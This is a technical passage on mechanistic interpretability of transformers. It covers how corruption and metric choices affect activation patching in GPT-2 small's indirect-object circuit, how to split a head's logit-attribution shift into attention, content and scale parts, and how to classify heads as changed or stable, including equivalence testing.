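Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption affects which heads a researcher finds. They used activation patching, so their results measure each head's total effect rather than its DLA. They ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted IOI prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run, and measured how far the original answer recovered. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

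The main experiment corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject in 500 prompts, either by replacing it with the other name or by adding noise. It measured recovery by logit difference, by the probability of the correct name, and by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean run's.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that helped | Heads that hurt |
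|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

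All of these heads belong to the 26-head circuit, but every setting missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda found them by leaving the second "John" unchanged and corrupting the first two names instead, either by replacing them with random names or by adding noise. With logit difference as the metric, both methods detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, and no other heads.

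The difference makes sense given what each corruption removes. If "Mary" and "John" are both still in the sentence, restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers to "Mary" at once. Redirecting attention doesn't help when "Mary" is missing, so only a head whose clean output already contains "Mary" can restore the answer. The detection threshold probably contributed too, because a few heads with very large effects raise the standard deviation and make it harder for heads with moderate effects to pass.

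The choice of metric matters most for heads that lower the right answer's score. After the second "John" became "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, so the probability metric missed head 11.10, which caused a fall of 0.022. Under noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which left more room to fall, and the probability metric detected both negative name movers. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the probability metric detected neither, although logit difference still worked.

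Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. With noise on the second "John", the name movers' average attention to the indirect object fell from 0.58 to 0.26, and their average attention to the first "John" was 0.21. This is weak evidence of disruption, since a working name mover should also divide its attention if it lacks information about which name was repeated.

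A second, more convincing test restores the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which should direct the name movers back to "Mary". This recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after token replacement, but only 49% after noise. Noise had therefore damaged something else that the name movers needed. Head 0.10 normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first, but noise also largely removed this attention, and two of the three metrics then classed the head as harmful.

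On other tasks, the method that gave the larger peak varied. In GPT-2 XL, patching groups of five MLP layers on factual-recall prompts gave a peak two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication.

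The clearest disagreement for attention heads came from prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. The answer tokens are two groups of years, and the logit difference is the summed logits of the later years minus those of the earlier years. By this metric, replacing "45" with "01" detected four heads that earlier studies had found by more sophisticated methods (6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1), as well as head 10.4. Of those four, noise detected only 7.10 and 9.1 by logit difference. It also detected 6.9 by probability or KL divergence, but missed 8.11 by every metric. With noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability.

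The methods agreed better on the most important heads in a small model that completes Python documentation. Earlier work had found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 were directly responsible for copying the answer, and all six combinations of corruption and metric detected them. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement with logit difference. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and describe their evidence that noise disrupts processing as tentative.

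### Using several corruptions

No single edit reveals every relevant head, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several sets of corrupted prompts. They recommend narrow edits for exploration, because a head's response to a small change helps identify what the head tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. In the IOI task, replacing all three names does this.

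Their made-up example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises "Prize". Replacing both words at random would suggest that the head and the neuron matter, but not show which word each one needs. If the head copies only "Nobel", replacing just "Peace" should leave the head's output nearly unchanged but stop the neuron from responding. Replacing just "Nobel" should affect both. The two results together describe the head better than either does alone.

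Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest calculating several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They regard agreement between metrics as stronger evidence than any single metric, and trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### Prompts that support two answers

Some prompts give the model a reason to produce either of two answers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) uses prompts that put a false statement before the start of a fact the model was supposed to know, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the false answer 96% of the time.

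Projecting each head's output onto the logit of the false answer minus that of the true one showed that heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 contributed strongly towards the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 contributed towards the true answer, and together supplied about 70% of all head contributions in that direction. In the IOI circuit, the first group consists of three name movers and a backup name mover, and the second consists of the two negative name movers.

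All of the strongly contributing heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the logit of the false answer, "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average over the prompts, rather than recalling the true answer, "Apple". They contributed less to the true answer than other heads in their layers. Raising the logit of "Apple" by the same amounts would have had the same effect on the logit difference, so a researcher has to examine each logit separately to see how a head supports an answer.

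An intervention supported this account. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Disabling both heads lowered it to 0.65%.

These prompts also make the choice of answer tokens harder. Suppose the clean prompt is "iPhone was developed by" and the corrupted one adds the false statement. A fixed-answer comparison can use "Apple" minus "Google" for both. For an answer-following comparison, the researcher must decide whether the corrupted prompt's right answer is "Apple", because it is true, or "Google", because it matches the redefinition in the prompt. The sign of every head's attribution on the corrupted prompt depends on that decision, so reporting the two tokens is clearer than calling one of them correct.

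Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to include only facts the model completed correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the prompts, the main findings about heads held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Llama 3.1 8B showed much less specialisation. Disabling the head that most favoured the false answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether more heads are involved in Llama or whether projecting head outputs on the logits misses the relevant heads.

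The prompt's wording affected GPT-2 small about as much as the attention boost did. When the second sentence repeated the first, the model gave the true answer 5% of the time without the boost and 46% with it. When the second sentence was a question instead ("What company developed iPhone?"), the model gave the true answer 50% of the time without the boost. The question prompts came from a smaller, separately filtered set, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but repeating the sentence clearly encourages copying.

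The subject matter also affected the result. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the true answer win in the vehicle, electronics, and internet and telecoms categories, but the false answer still won in all the others. Replacing "Honda Aviator" would also remove the word "Honda", so a head that copies words could show the same shift as one that recalls which company makes the product.

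## Why a head's contribution changes when the input changes

Different changes inside a model can produce the same attribution shift. A name mover head's contribution to the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit falls if the head attends less to "Mary", if it copies less from "Mary", or if the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a larger number. All three quantities appear in the formula for direct logit attribution (DLA), so a researcher can calculate how much each contributes to the shift.

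### An exact split of the shift

In shorter notation, the formula that splits a head's DLA by source token is:

$$\text{DLA} = \frac{g}{\sigma}, \qquad g = \sum_j A_j\, v_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on source token $j$. The projected content $v_j$ is the effect, before scaling, that the head's output would have on the answer if the head attended only to that token. The attribution shift is $g'/\sigma' - g/\sigma$, where primes mark the corrupted run.

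The split uses an identity that holds for the change in any product:

$$a'b' - ab = (a'-a)\,\frac{b+b'}{2} + \frac{a+a'}{2}\,(b'-b)$$

Each factor's change is multiplied by the midpoint of the other factor, and the cross terms cancel when the right-hand side is expanded. Applying the identity to $g$ and $1/\sigma$, and then to attention and content, gives three parts:

$$\text{attention part} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,\frac{v_j+v'_j}{2}$$

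$$\text{content part} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j \frac{A_j+A'_j}{2}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

$$\text{scale part} = \frac{g+g'}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

In these formulas, $1/s$ is the average of $1/\sigma$ and $1/\sigma'$. The three parts always add up to the shift. If the scale is the same in both runs, the scale part is zero and the other two add up to the whole shift.

In an invented example, a head's attention to "Mary" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the projected content of "Mary" from 4.0 to 3.0. The scale is 1 in both runs and the other tokens have no projected content, so the head's DLA falls from 2.4 to 1.2, a change of −1.2. The drop in attention accounts for −0.7 of this (−0.2 times the midpoint content of 3.5), and the drop in content accounts for the remaining −0.5 (−1.0 times the midpoint attention of 0.5).

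If only the attention had changed, the DLA would have fallen by 0.8, and if only the content had changed, it would have fallen by 0.6. These add up to 1.4, which is 0.2 more than the actual fall, because reducing attention to a token lowers the DLA by less when the token's content also contributes less. Using the midpoints splits this overlap equally between the two changes.

Other exact splits assign the overlap differently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the content change by the new attention weights and the attention change by the old content. In the example, this would give −0.4 for content and −0.8 for attention. This split suits an experiment that starts from a clean run, then disturbs it. But exchanging the two prompts would change the attention part from −0.8 to +0.6, not +0.8. With midpoints, exchanging the prompts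 only reverses the signs, so they are preferable when either prompt could serve as the clean one.

The sum has to cover every source token because attention weights add up to 1, so the 0.2 that "Mary" lost must have gone to other tokens. If it had all gone to "John", with a projected content of −4.0, the attention part would have been −1.5 instead of −0.7.

The choice of answer tokens also affects how the change is split between attention and content. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and a name mover shifts its attention from "Mary" to "John". In a fixed-answer comparison, the content of each name stays the same, so the whole change in the head's contribution comes from attention. In an answer-following comparison, the answer direction reverses, so the content of both names appears to change sign even though the head reads the same vectors. A fixed-answer comparison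 is therefore better for making the split. The alternative is to match tokens by role, comparing the indirect object in one prompt with the indirect object in the other.

### What each part suggests about the cause

A large attention part means the head is reading from different places. The query at the final token may have changed because earlier components wrote something different there, or the keys may have changed because the source tokens did. Zou and colleagues separate these two causes the same way they separate attention from content. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so its change divides into a part from the keys and a part from the query.

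A token can also lose attention without any change in its own score, because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. In the example, attention to "Mary" would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 if its score stayed the same and every other token's score rose by 0.81.

A large content part means the vectors at the source tokens have changed. The simplest reason is that the corruption replaced the token. If the token is the same in both prompts, earlier layers must have brought different information to its position. Each attention layer also normalises its input, so extra information at the position of "Mary" can shrink the part of the vector that identifies the name. This effect belongs to the content part because the scale part covers only the final normalisation.

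Researchers often look only at attention patterns when they want to explain a changed head. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) proposes a procedure for finding weak points in a circuit. The researcher generates inputs that the model gets wrong, calculates each component's logit attribution on them, looks for large negative values, and then inspects attention patterns, among other things, to find the cause. Comparing each attribution with its value on a clean prompt would make this search more selective, because a head such as 10.7 lowers the right answer's logit even when the model succeeds. If the shift between the two prompts came mainly from content, the attention patterns could look normal.

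*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) makes a similar point about altered prompts in general. Altering a prompt affects queries, keys and values together, so a change in attention does not fully explain a change in the output.

Two experiments suggest that content is often the larger factor. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, each B or C, and changed the number of Bs from 50 to 150. They measured how this changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. For representative heads, they transferred only the attention pattern or only the content from one condition to the other. A score of 1 means the transfer reproduced the whole effect of changing the count, and 0 means it brought the model no closer.

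| Order of the symbols | Attention only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| All Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Content dominated in three of the four orders, but attention scored slightly higher when the Cs came first. The balance therefore depends on how the prompt is arranged as well as on what the edit changes. The two scores in each row don't have to add up to 1, because the interventions' effects pass through later layers and neither transfer isolates the overlap between attention and content.

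Zou and colleagues kept the text fixed and added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten tokens. They asked the model which token they had altered. In Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models, they studied a group of heads that influence whether the model reports any change. Removing the content part of those heads' response lowered accuracy more than removing the attention part. Within the attention scores, removing the keys' part lowered accuracy more than removing the query's. Their method counts the overlap between content and attention as content, and the overlap between keys and query as keys, which probably exaggerates both differences somewhat. The result is still plausible because they altered the source tokens directly.

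The size of the change at a source token poorly predicted the heads' response. For concepts that the models located more accurately, the main components of the content change were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but their alignment with the heads' attention was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong. Similarly, a large change in the vector at "Mary" adds nothing to the content part of a DLA shift unless the head reads that change and writes it along the answer direction.

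### When the scale changes every contribution

If the final scale rises by 10%, every contribution is divided by 1.1 and so shrinks by about 9%, even if every component's output is unchanged. A head's contribution of +2.4 would fall to +2.18, and a contribution of −1.0 would rise to −0.91.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for the effect of a changed scale on a logit after an experimenter replaces one late head's output. The same algebra applies to a single component's contribution in two runs:

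$$\Delta\text{DLA} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{DLA}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the component's shift if the clean scale applied to both runs. The first term is proportional to the clean contribution, so the heads with the largest clean contributions show the largest false shifts.

A small drift by the same percentage across all heads therefore suggests that the scale changed. On a plot of corrupted against clean DLA, such heads lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 0.91 in this example. A drift by the same number of logits would need another explanation. The researcher can check the scale directly by comparing $\sigma$, which is recorded in both runs. The starting vector at the final token provides another check. If the two prompts end with the same token at the same position, this vector is identical in both,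 so any shift in its contribution comes from the scale.

Dividing both runs by the same scale fixes this. It doesn't require running the model again, because it changes only the last step of the calculation. The clean run's scale is the simplest choice. Using $s$ from the split instead leaves exactly the attention and content parts.

If the corrupted scale in the earlier example were 10% larger, the head's DLA would fall to 1.09 instead of 1.2, a shift of −1.31. The split would assign −0.67 to attention, −0.48 to content and −0.16 to the scale. With the common scale $s$, the head's shift would be −1.15.

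When both runs use a common scale, the corrupted run's contributions no longer add up to its real logit difference, because they omit the change in scale, which did affect the model's output. It makes sense to leave this effect out of comparisons between heads and report it once, for the whole model.

In GPT-2, the correction is probably small for closely matched prompts. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) cites earlier observations that the residual stream's standard deviation varies little between runs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. But small corrections matter when a researcher is studying small shifts. A 2% rise in the scale would lower a contribution of 2.4 by about 0.05.

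Dividing by a common scale after the run is much safer than freezing the scales while the model runs. The same work found that freezing all of GPT-2's normalisation scales at once broke the model beyond repair, so they had to be frozen gradually during further training. Each frozen scale was an average over several prompts.

Fixing the scales to their values from a matching run is less drastic. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small to study how other heads respond when the name movers are disabled. With the scales fixed, the measured growth of the known backup heads fell only from 0.076 to 0.062, but the average for the remaining heads went from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had hidden this small general decline when the scales were free to change. The experiment compared an intact model with a damaged one, but rescaling could also hide such a decline in a comparison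 between two prompts.

The scale part disappears in a model that has no final normalisation. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes versions of GPT-2 trained without any normalisation, and others that kept only the final one. Those that kept it still need the correction, because DLA divides by the final normalisation's scale.

### How the shifts add up

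Since the contributions on each prompt add up to its logit difference, their shifts must add up to the change in the logit difference:

$$L' - L = \sum_c \Delta\text{DLA}_c + (\beta' - \beta)$$

The sum runs over every component and the attention layers' output biases, and $\beta$ is the contribution of the final normalisation's bias. Each run has to use its own scale. If both runs use the common scale $s$ instead, the equation needs an extra term, the scale part for the whole model. With a clean logit difference of 3.5 and no bias, a 10% rise in scale alone would make that term −0.32.

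In a fixed-answer comparison, $\beta$ is the same in both runs and cancels, but it may not cancel in an answer-following comparison. In Nanda's example, the bias of about 1 logit towards "John" contributes −1 when the right answer is "Mary" and +1 when it is "John". Swapping the roles of the names therefore adds about 2 logits to the change in the model's score, none of which comes from the heads. A researcher who left out the bias would find that the heads' shifts and the model's shift differ by about 2 logits.

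The shifts can sum to a small number even when individual shifts are large. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a name mover shifts by −1.2, a negative name mover by +0.6, a backup name mover by +0.5 and everything else by −0.1. The logit difference changes by only −0.2, while the sizes of the shifts add up to 2.4. Someone who looked only at the model's output would conclude that the corruption did almost nothing. Comparing the two totals reveals the cancellation, but the sizes have to be added for each component separately, because the −0.1 for "everything else" could itself consist of large shifts that cancel.

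Gao and Gao's results on flipped sentence classes show a milder version of this. The two groups of attention layers alone would have lowered the model's preference by 1.48 nats, but the late MLPs offset part of this drop, and the preference fell by 1.33 nats.

Li and colleagues also add up the shifts over sets of heads, without dividing by the scale. They sampled 500 sets for each order of symbols and compared each set's summed shift with the effect of setting those heads' outputs to zero. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Zeroing sets with a larger summed shift therefore tended to have a larger effect, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the sum predicts the size of the effect.

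### Name movers when the repeated name is removed

If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" in the running example with "Alice", a name mover should split its attention between "Mary" and the first "John".

Part of the split follows from word order, without any measurement. Each token in GPT-2 small attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so everything before the edit is identical in the two runs, including the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John". The keys and projected content of these two names are therefore also identical. Any change in the ratio of attention between them must come from the query at the final token, and only the tokens from "Alice" onwards can contribute to the content part.

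The table shows a possible result for one name mover, with invented values and a fixed scale of 1.

| Source token | Attention | Projected content | Attention part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.60 → 0.35 | 4.0 → 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| First John | 0.10 → 0.35 | −4.0 → −4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Second John → Alice | 0.05 → 0.05 | −4.0 → 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| All others | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
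| Total | | | −2.0 | +0.2 |

The head's DLA falls from 1.8 to 0, almost entirely because of attention.

If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, the head could have the same attention weights and again end at 0. The shift would still be −1.8, but the attention part would be −1.0 and the content part −0.8, because "Mary" and "John" are no longer in the prompt. So the split depends on the corruption as well as the head. Removing only the repetition is a better test of whether a name mover has lost the signal that directs its attention.

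Wang and colleagues found evidence that the change in the name movers comes from heads upstream. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output to the name movers' queries with the output from a three-name sentence, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They also reversed or randomised the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send. The model's logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where 1 is the original signal, −1 is a reversed one and, for the name signal, 0 is an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. If the formula also held with neither signal present, the logit difference would be about zero, as expected if the name movers can't tell the two names apart.

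Wang and colleagues plotted the name movers' attention before and after these interventions, but did not list it beside each head's DLA for the same pairs of prompts. Their published averages are not enough to reconstruct the split, because averaging a product generally gives a different result from multiplying the averages. If a head had attention of 0.9 and content of 5 on one prompt, and attention of 0.1 and content of 1 on another, its average DLA would be 2.3 at a scale of 1, but multiplying the averages would give 1.5. The split has to be calculated for each pair of prompts and then averaged.

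The nearest published figures compare two models instead of two prompts. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. After three epochs, the DLA of head 10.10, a backup name mover, had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Transferring only the attention patterns of the circuit's heads from the fine-tuned model to the original improved the original's performance, so at least some of the gain came from attention. Fine-tuning can also change a head's value and output matrices, which stay fixed when one model is given two prompts, so here a change in the content part could come from those matrices as well as from the head's input.

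### Opposite changes in a stable head

A head's DLA can stay the same while its attention and content both change. In another invented example, a head's attention to "Mary" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the projected content of "Mary" falls from 4.5 to 3.0. The scale is fixed at 1 and other tokens contribute nothing. The DLA is 1.8 in both runs because the attention part (+0.75) and the content part (−0.75) cancel.

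A corruption could leave the head's direct logit attribution (DLA) unchanged if it made "Mary" easier to find but left less information about the name at its position, and these two effects cancelled out. A second corruption that had only one of these effects would then change the head's DLA.

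## Criteria for calling a head changed or stable

After measuring each head's DLA on the clean and corrupted prompts, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which heads have changed. A rule that works for a strong head can fail for a weak one. The table gives invented contributions, in logits, for six heads, averaged over many pairs of prompts. For simplicity, these heads supply the model's whole logit difference, which goes from 3.42 to 3.43.

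| Head | Clean → corrupted | Shift | Relative shift | Share of logit difference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 → 1.9 | −0.1 | −5% | 58% → 55% | active and stable |
| B | 2.0 → 0.1 | −1.9 | −95% | 58% → 3% | lost |
| C | 0.02 → 0.03 | +0.01 | +50% | 1% → 1% | inactive |
| D | 0.1 → 1.2 | +1.1 | +1,100% | 3% → 35% | recruited |
| E | −1.5 → −0.6 | +0.9 | +60% | −44% → −17% | weakened suppressor |
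| F | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 23% → 23% | stable only on average |

Head F's contribution rises by 1 logit on half of the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half.

### What each rule measures and where it fails

Under the simplest rule, a head has changed if its absolute shift, $|k-c|$, exceeds a fixed number of logits, where $c$ and $k$ are its average DLA on the clean and corrupted prompts. With a cut-off of 0.2, only heads B, D and E have changed. The result is easy to interpret because every head's shift is in the same units. But a fall of 0.3 counts the same for a head that started at 0.4 as for one that started at 4.0. Heads A and C are also both classed as stable, although A supports the answer in both runs and C does almost nothing in either.

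The relative shift divides by the size of the clean contribution:

$$r = \frac{k-c}{|c|}$$

The relative shift distinguishes between a fall from 0.4 and a fall from 4.0, but it is unreliable near zero. Head C, for example, rises by 50% on a shift of only 0.01 logits. The absolute value in the denominator matters for heads that contribute negatively to the right answer. Without it, head E would have a relative shift of −60%, which looks like a loss of support even though its contribution rose by 0.9.

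A head's share is its contribution divided by the logit difference in the same run. Shares help when the model is more confident on one set of prompts than on the other, but a head's share can also change because other components change. If another corruption left head A's contribution at 1.9 but cut the model's logit difference to 0.5, the head's share would jump from 58% to 380%. If the corruption removes the repeated name, the logit difference is close to zero, so the share is meaningless.

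Small denominators cause the same problem in published ratios. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that identifies which jets (sprays of particles in a collider) come from top quarks. They copied one head's output at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, then divided the resulting change in the logit difference by the gap between the two runs. A score of +1 means the head restored the clean value exactly, and one head scored +4.25. But the average clean and corrupted logit differences were 0.021 and 0.089, so that score corresponds to a change of only about 0.29 logits. Disabling the same head lowered the logit difference for top-quark jets by 1.49. The head probably matters, but the ratio is poor evidence of how much.

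Sign agreement, meaning that $c$ and $k$ are both positive or both negative, is a weaker criterion. Head B satisfies it despite losing 95% of its contribution, while a head that moved only from 0.02 to −0.01 would fail. The criterion is more useful when applied to each pair of prompts separately. If head F contributed 0.8 on every clean prompt, it would contribute 1.8 on half of the corrupted prompts and −0.2 on the rest, so its sign would agree in only half of the pairs. When the corruption swaps the two names' roles, this check needs an answer-following comparison, because a name mover that still works changes sign in a fixed-answer comparison.

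Signs can also show whether a result depends on the type of corruption. Rai and Ganguly corrupted jets in two ways, by replacing their particles and by exchanging whole jets. All six heads in their circuit kept the same sign, although the scores were 7–41% smaller with the second method. They attribute this to a smaller gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but dividing by a smaller gap makes a score larger, so the heads' effects must have shrunk proportionally more than the gap did. They could not compare these scores with scores from Gaussian noise, because the noise reversed the sign of the gap and so would have reversed the sign of the score for any given change in the logit difference. DLA avoids this problem because its formula does not divide by the gap.

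Rank correlation measures whether the heads keep their order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the heads' ranks on the two sets of prompts:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(c),\ \text{rank}(k)\big)$$

The rank correlation between clean and corrupted contributions is 0.70 for the six invented heads, even though three of them changed a great deal. It would be 1 if every contribution fell by half. In a full model, most heads contribute so little that their order is largely noise, so it makes sense to calculate the correlation over active heads only. Even then, it describes the whole group and cannot classify any one head as changed or stable.

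An outlier rule compares each head's shift $\Delta_h$ with the shifts of the other heads:

$$z_h = \frac{\Delta_h - \bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average shift over heads and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation. For the six heads, the standard deviation is 1.06, so even head B is only 1.8 standard deviations from the average and falls short of a cut-off of 2. If the same six heads belonged to a model with 144 heads and none of the others shifted, the standard deviation would fall to 0.20, and heads B, D and E would be 9.6, 5.5 and 4.5 standard deviations from the average. An outlier rule is therefore good for finding unusual heads, but it can't establish that the rest are stable, because a corruption that weakened every head equally would produce no outliers.

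### The size and direction of a head's output

A researcher can also compare the whole vectors that a head writes in the two runs, $a$ and $a'$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, a') = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert a' \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity can disagree with DLA in both directions. Take the made-up head that writes $(2, 1, -1)$ on the clean prompt, with the answer direction $(1, 0, -1)$ and a scale of 2. If it writes $(2, -5, -1)$ on the corrupted prompt, the cosine similarity is 0 but its DLA is still 1.5, because the answer direction is 0 in the only entry that changed. If it instead writes $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$, the cosine similarity is 1 but its DLA has halved. A low similarity with an unchanged DLA can still matter, since later components may read the part that changed.

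Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, measured size and direction separately. They gave models several descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". In the middle and late layers they found a subspace, a limited set of directions in the residual stream, that carried information about the concept. They projected each head's output onto this subspace and compared the result, $U$, with the projection of the whole stream, $Y$:

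$$\text{strength} = \frac{\lVert U \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\langle U, Y \rangle}{\lVert U \rVert\, \lVert Y \rVert}$$

Strength uses squared lengths, so a head whose projected output is a tenth as long as the stream's has a strength of only 0.01. Strength is never negative, but alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and would be negative for a head that opposed the existing representation. Multiplying alignment by the square root of strength gives the fraction of $Y$ that the head supplies along $Y$'s own direction, which is the nearest equivalent to a head's share of the logit difference.

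Xu and colleagues chose which heads to describe by patching each head from a clean run into a corrupted one and keeping those with a statistically significant effect. In Llama-3.1 70B, corrupting the example descriptions or words selected heads mainly in layers 17–40. Corrupting the new description selected later heads, including some in the last two layers. The selected heads in early and middle layers had higher strength and alignment than other heads. In later layers their strength fell while their alignment stayed high, so a rule based only on size could miss late heads that still write in the relevant direction. Strength and alignment are measured relative to a concept subspace, not an answer's logit, so they complement DLA but cannot replace it.

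### Why a stable head must first be active

A head that contributes nothing in either run passes almost any test of stability. Head C stays within 0.2 logits because its contribution on the clean input was already close to zero. Most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads aren't in the IOI circuit, so counting every unchanged head as stable would make nearly any corruption appear to have little effect.

The researcher therefore needs an activity threshold, the smallest contribution that counts as taking part, and a stability margin, the largest shift that is still too small to matter. With an activity threshold of 0.5 and a stability margin of 0.2 (also invented), the six heads fall into the classes in the table. Head A is active and its average shift is within the margin. Head B is no longer active, while head D has become active, perhaps compensating for B. To count as lost, a head must fall below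 the threshold and shift by more than the margin, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does not count.

Head E pushes against the answer in both runs, but less strongly in the second. In the IOI circuit, such a head would be a negative name mover. Weakening it raises the logit difference, so a researcher who looked only for falls in DLA would miss the change.

"Inactive" here refers only to a head's direct contribution, so an S-inhibition head can be inactive and still determine where the name movers attend. One corruption can also affect different heads in different ways. Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that on adversarial prompts some heads' activations fall while others persist.

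### Testing whether a head is stable

A non-significant difference between two runs does not show that a head is stable, because the sample may have been too small or too noisy to detect a real change. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes inferring the absence of an effect from a non-significant result as a common error. A statistical test cannot confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but it can rule out differences large enough to matter.

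The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests (TOST). *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets it out for comparing machine-learning results. It reverses the usual starting assumption, so that the null hypothesis is a difference that matters:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true average shift and $\delta$ is the stability margin. For paired prompts, the researcher calculates the shift for each of $n$ pairs, then the average $\bar{D}$ and its standard error $SE$, which is the standard deviation of the shifts divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The two test statistics are:

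$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\bar{D}+\delta}{SE}, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\bar{D}-\delta}{SE}$$

A large positive $t_{\text{lower}}$ is evidence against a shift of $-\delta$ or below, and a large negative $t_{\text{upper}}$ is evidence against a shift of $+\delta$ or above. The researcher can call the average stable only if both tests succeed, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies this paired form to ten models, comparing two types of probe (small predictors trained on a model's activations) with a margin of ±0.03.

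Equivalently, the average shift passes at the 5% level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, each of the two tests is one-sided and has its own 5% error rate.

Suppose head A's shifts have an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the margin is 0.2. The table compares two cases to show how the verdict depends on the number of prompts.

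| Pairs of prompts | Ordinary test against zero | 90% interval for the shift | Inside ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not significant (p = 0.54) | −0.39 to +0.19 | no |
| 100 | significant (p = 0.048) | −0.18 to −0.02 | yes |

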